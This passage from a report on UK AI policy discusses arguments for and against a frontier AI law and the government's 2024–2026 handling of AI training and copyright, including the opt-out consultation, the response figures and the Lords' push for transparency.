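Reynolds made the strongest case for waiting. Britain has no company at the frontier, so it depends on foreign developers, who could respond to a strict law by releasing their models elsewhere first. British companies and public bodies would then have to defend themselves with older tools than their attackers had. According to Guardian reporting summarised by Constantin, officials also worried that a new regulator might lead American companies to withdraw the early access they voluntarily give AISI. That access is valuable. AISI had just found that two OpenAI systems could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours.

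The main argument for legislating is that AISI's access to models depends on companies' goodwill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identified ten gaps in the country's protection. These included having no statutory power to get access to models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to stop a dangerous system. The committee argued that such safeguards would also help the economy, because people will not adopt AI they don't trust.

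Narayan's October speech offers some support for this view. He recalled that Britain's early factory laws had achieved little until 1833, when the state created an inspectorate to enforce them, and concluded that expertise matters as much as legislation. But the 1833 Act also gave inspectors a legal right to enter factories, and AISI has no similar right.

The argument has also become stronger since Labour made its pledge. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie concedes that it then rested largely on what AI might be able to do one day, but argues that those capabilities have now arrived. Others want a much larger law than Labour promised. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), MPs and peers called for a single AI regulator and rules covering the whole supply chain.

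Much depends on whether companies would keep their models out of Britain. Byrne thinks Parliament can set terms for any AI sold in the country. The available figures give Reynolds limited support. Compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, according to research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that Smith cites against regulation. Britain had no frontier law, so such a law cannot explain its 7%. The EU has a far broader AI law than anything Labour proposed, and its figure was only four percentage points higher. Even so, one late release could matter a great deal if it was the model defenders most needed.

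The risk was probably smallest for the narrow bill of 2024. Transformer expected it to largely formalise promises the companies had already made, and the leading developers were already letting AISI test their models. They might still have objected to penalties, or to American politicians seeing them accept foreign rules. The government delayed the bill and then widened it, so it never found out whether they would have objected to the narrow version.

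## How did the government handle AI and copyright, and what was Clark's part?

Five months after Clark took office, the government proposed letting AI developers copy protected works for training unless the owners objected. Writers, musicians and publishers fought the proposal, and the House of Lords held up a data bill in a related dispute. Ministers stopped supporting the proposal in March 2026. Copyright fell within Clark's brief because she was responsible for the Intellectual Property Office. She met both sides and answered MPs' written questions, but Kyle and Bryant made the government's case in the Commons.

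### When training a model needs a licence

Developers train large models on billions of texts, images and recordings. They copy these works when they download them and convert them into a usable form, and may copy them again during training. In Britain, copying a protected work infringes copyright unless the owner has licensed the copying or an exception covers it.

Two copyright exceptions come close to covering AI training, but the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes both as limited. One allows temporary copies that are an essential part of a technical process and have no economic value of their own. The other, in place since 2014, lets researchers analyse works by computer, but only for non-commercial purposes. A company training a commercial model in Britain will therefore usually need licences.

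Most large developers avoid the problem by training elsewhere, usually in the United States. Copying falls under the law of the country where it happens, and American developers argue that their country's "fair use" rule covers training. More than 70 American lawsuits involve copyright and AI, most of them about fair use.

In 2025 the High Court ruled on whether bringing a model trained abroad into the country can infringe copyright under British law. The case was between the picture agency Getty Images and Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The judge held that a model could in principle be an infringing copy, but only if it contained copies of protected works, and there was no evidence that Stable Diffusion did.

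Most rights holders liked the law as it stood but found it hard to enforce, because developers seldom disclose what they train on. They wanted compulsory disclosure, often called transparency. Developers complained that British law was stricter than American, Japanese or EU law, which made training in Britain riskier and more expensive. The Conservatives had twice failed to settle the matter. They dropped a plan to let companies copy works for commercial training, then abandoned a voluntary code in February 2024, according to Wiggin's *Copyright and Generative AI*.

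### What Clark said before the consultation

Clark met the British Copyright Council, which represents rights holders, and other creative bodies on 17 September 2024. In a letter on 25 October, the British Copyright Council (2024) asked her to rule out any new copyright exception and to make developers keep detailed records of the works they used. It specifically opposed the EU's system, which lets developers copy works unless the owner opts out. Less than eight weeks later, the government made a similar system its preferred option. Clark had therefore heard the main objection in advance, though her view of it is unknown.

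Clark's public remarks that autumn were more confident than events justified. At the Labour conference in September, she said she was "in the process of bringing forward legislation" to clarify how developers could use protected works, and suggested that a consultation could start in October. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, she later said instead that the government was holding round tables with the two sides.

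Clark also gave a deadline at the Times Tech Summit, but law firms reported it differently. Pinsent Masons' *‘Good news’ as copyright and AI stand-off to end within months* reported her as saying the dispute would be resolved by the end of the year, through legislation or a change of policy. Gill Dennis, a lawyer at the firm, called that ambitious given the months of failed talks. Wiggin reported only that Clark expected a solution to be proposed by then. She met the deadline Wiggin reported with two weeks to spare, but missed the one Pinsent Masons reported, as the dispute was still going on two years later.

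### The proposal of December 2024

The consultation ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. DSIT, the culture department and the Intellectual Property Office published it jointly, with four options:

- **Option 0:** leave the law as it is.
- **Option 1:** strengthen copyright so that developers need licences in all cases.
- **Option 2:** create a broad text and data mining exception, letting developers copy works for training without a licence and with few or no restrictions.
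- **Option 3:** create a similar exception, but let owners opt out by formally reserving their rights, and require more openness from developers.

Ministers preferred option 3. Suppose a novelist has posted three chapters of a book on her website. Under existing law, a company that copies them in Britain to train a commercial model needs her permission. Under option 3, the company could have copied them without a licence or payment unless she had reserved her rights in a form that software can read. One such method is a robots.txt file, which gives instructions to programs that collect web pages.

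The novelist would have kept some protection even without opting out. The exception applied only to works a developer could lawfully access, so rights holders were confident it would not cover a pirated copy of her novel. It also covered only copying for analysis, so she could still have sued if the company's chatbot reproduced a substantial part of her chapters.

It was less clear whether a reservation would cover copies elsewhere. A magazine might publish a chapter of a writer's book online without a reservation, or the writer might opt out after a company had already downloaded the book. Rights holders wanted a reservation to cover every copy of a work, while developers wanted to check for one only when they collected a page. OpenAI feared that it would otherwise have to check its data for new reservations before every training run, remove works and retrain.

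Bryant presented the plan to MPs on 18 December. In his statement, which appears in StreetGuide's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he said that the exception, the opt-out and transparency depended on one another, and that ministers would not proceed without a workable technical system for opting out. He described the consultation as a joint effort between departments and between himself and Clark, and said the two had met dozens, if not hundreds, of organisations.

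### Would an opt-out have worked?

Many creators objected on principle. UK Music, which represents the music industry, argued that copyright depends on permission and that nobody should assume consent. Others thought an opt-out would favour large companies, because a freelance illustrator has less time and legal knowledge than a film studio to track down hundreds of images and reserve the rights to them.

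The practical objection to the ministers' preferred option was that it depended on technology nobody had. Dan Conway of the Publishers Association said that nobody anywhere had outlined a "water-tight" way of reserving rights, as Pinsent Masons reported. When an MP asked Bryant for successful examples of an opt-out, he said there were none. He reasonably wanted AI companies to build a system so simple that "opt out might look remarkably like opt in".

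Some AI developers opposed option 3 for the opposite reason. They thought that if opting out was made easy, so many owners would do it that the exception would be of little use. The government later accepted that either side could be right, and officials could not predict which. If most owners opted out, little would change from the existing law. If few did, option 3 would work much like the broad exception in option 2, and owners trying to sell licences would be competing with free material.

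The expected economic gain was also doubtful. Developers could already train models in countries with looser rules, and energy costs and computing power also influence where they train. The government's 2026 report concluded that an opt-out exception might not be decisive for many of them. The exception could have helped small British firms more, since many train existing models further for specific uses, such as legal research, and cannot easily move that work abroad.

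Supporters included the IP Federation, which represents innovative companies and wanted the change "without delay". The Startup Coalition argued that developers would train on British works abroad whatever Parliament did, so Britain would lose the economic benefit without protecting anyone. This is a strong reason to doubt that copyright law alone would stop the copying, but it does not show that an exception would bring much training to Britain.

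### What the responses showed

The government received 11,520 responses and published two breakdowns of them. The first, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress under Section 137* (2025), covered only people who used the online form. The March 2026 report added the preferences of people who replied by email.

| Option | Online responses only | Online and email responses |
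|---|---|---|
| 0: leave the law as it is | 7% | 10% |
| 1: licences in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| 2: broad exception | 0.5% | Very few |
| 3: exception with opt-out | 3% | 3% |

These figures do not measure public opinion, because people chose whether to respond and most respondents came from the creative industries. More than 3,000 responses used templates circulated by campaigners and other interested groups. Even if all of these had supported option 1, removing them would leave its support above 70%.

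Support for option 1 was also less radical than it looks, since the law already required licences for most commercial training. Many of its supporters wanted transparency and easier enforcement more than new rights. The government promised that people would read every response without using AI, and the Intellectual Property Office assigned about 80 officials to the job.

### Clark's written answers, and the ministers who led in the Commons

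Clark answered MPs' written questions on copyright throughout the spring and summer of 2025, mostly by describing the process. On 1 April an MP asked what discussions the Secretary of State had held about the effect of the proposals on the economy. Clark replied on 9 April, mentioning a round table Kyle had held with the creative sector in March (Parallel Parliament, *Copyright*, 2025). On 28 April she gave the number of responses and said proposals would follow "in due course" (Parallel Parliament, *Arts*, 2025).

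In another answer that day, Clark responded to an MP who had asked whether the government would require transparency, and compensation for works that companies had already used. She said that anyone who copies protected work in Britain without a licence or an exception is infringing copyright, but she did not mention compensation for past use. The government's statement launching the consultation, UK Parliament's *AI and Copyright Consultation* (2024), had called the application of the law to AI training "disputed" and said that uncertainty was holding back both industries. Clark's wording was closer to what rights holders had been saying.

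Five days earlier, MPs had debated the subject in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. Bryant, not Clark, replied for the government, according to the Hansard text in Parallel Parliament's *Intellectual Property* (2025). He called training models on pirated books "patently wrong" and said newspapers had reported that Meta had used his own writing this way. He admitted that robots.txt did not suit creators who advertised their work online and did not want to disappear from the internet. He hoped to have a better system within 12 to 18 months, and said the government had not yet adequately considered AI's effect on intellectual property.

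Kyle went further in a Commons debate on 22 May, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025). He said he regretted naming a preferred option because it had made him appear to take sides. He had thought an opt-out could bring the two industries together, but now accepted that it could not. He also called existing copyright law "very certain" but "not fit for purpose", although his department had complained of uncertainty five months earlier.

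Clark's later answers did not reflect Kyle's change of position. On 25 June she wrote that officials were still analysing responses and that the government would report to Parliament by December. In July an MP asked about Clifford's idea of a copyright-cleared collection of British media for training AI. Clark pointed to a planned Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace for licensing digitised cultural works, and said that Kyle and officials had held the discussions about it. She was still handling Intellectual Property Office business in her last week, when she told a Commons committee about a consultation on design rights (Clark, 2025, *Launch of consultation on improving the UK designs system*).

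### The Lords' fight for transparency

The Data (Use and Access) Bill covered matters such as digital identity checks and data protection, and did not mention AI training when ministers introduced it in October 2024. Baroness Kidron, who belongs to no party, led peers in using the bill to press for transparency from AI developers. The Lords added clauses requiring developers to comply with UK copyright law and to disclose the material they trained on and the programs they used to collect it, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2025). The Commons removed the clauses, and the two Houses then sent the bill back and forth for about five weeks.

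Kyle opposed the version that MPs debated on 22 May because it gave ministers powers without specifying how to use them, and contained no means of enforcement. These objections to the drafting had some merit. He wanted one law covering transparency, licensing and technical standards together, and soon afterwards planned to include copyright in a broader AI bill. Rights holders replied that they needed help immediately, and several Labour MPs asked him to take reserve powers in the meantime, but he refused.

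Kidron then proposed a less demanding amendment, 49F, which would have made the government publish a draft transparency bill within three months of completing its report on copyright and AI, according to UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*. The Commons rejected that too. On 4 June, she told peers that preventing creators from finding out who had taken their work was "not neutral; it is aiding and abetting", as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025). Peers insisted on the amendment.

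The whole bill could have failed if both Houses had kept insisting on their positions, as the government warned peers, according to the debate in Westminster Brief. Bryant argued that further delay could also endanger the EU's agreement to let personal data flow freely to Britain. Kidron had already promised to accept whatever the Commons decided next, which protected the bill but left the Lords with little to bargain with.

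Westminster Brief sets out the final concessions, which Bryant offered on 10 June. Ministers had already agreed to publish an economic assessment of the four options and a report on transparency, licensing, technical standards and access to data. They now promised to publish both within nine months instead of twelve, update Parliament within six, and also cover enforcement and models trained abroad. The Lords accepted the concessions the next day, and the bill became law on 19 June. Peers had won deadlines but no duty on AI companies to disclose anything, and Hogan Lovells called the result "much watered down".

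### What the government decided after Clark left

Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, met the first deadline on 15 December 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's progress statement described four expert groups, on technical standards, transparency, licensing and wider support for creators, but announced no policy.

The full report, published on 18 March 2026, said an opt-out exception was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". Kyle had conceded ten months earlier that it could not unite the two sides. The government chose no replacement, citing a lack of consensus and too little evidence. It said it would watch court cases, foreign laws and the licensing market before deciding on reform. The accompanying impact assessment found the economic effect of existing copyright law uncertain, though the government thought the law might be limiting growth.

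Creators kept their existing rights, but the government offered only to develop "best practice" on transparency. It also declined to extend copyright law to training that had already taken place abroad, because some developers might withdraw their models from Britain. Ministers later used much the same argument against a frontier AI law.

Licensing had started without any copyright reform. The Independent Publishers Guild told the consultation that 39% of its members had licensed work to AI companies or were discussing it. But the Creators' Rights Alliance, which represents individual authors and illustrators, said that few deals benefited individuals and that any payments would be very small.

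Progress slowed further after Burnham broke up DSIT in July 2026. In October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to the creative industries minister, Ian Murray, to ask which minister was now in charge of AI and copyright. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked when the government would start a consultation on AI imitations of people's voices and faces, which it had planned for that summer. Bryant had hoped to have a working system for creators to control their work online within 18 months, but after that time Dinenage was still waiting for a review of how this could be done.

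A petition for compulsory disclosure had passed 10,000 signatures by then. In its August reply, published with Phelan in *Protect creators' rights*, the government again offered to look at best practice.

The courts may clarify part of the law first. Getty took its case against Stability AI to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, but Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* warns that the ruling will leave some questions open. The ruling could settle when importing a model trained abroad infringes copyright, but it would not give British creators a right to know whether a developer had used their work.
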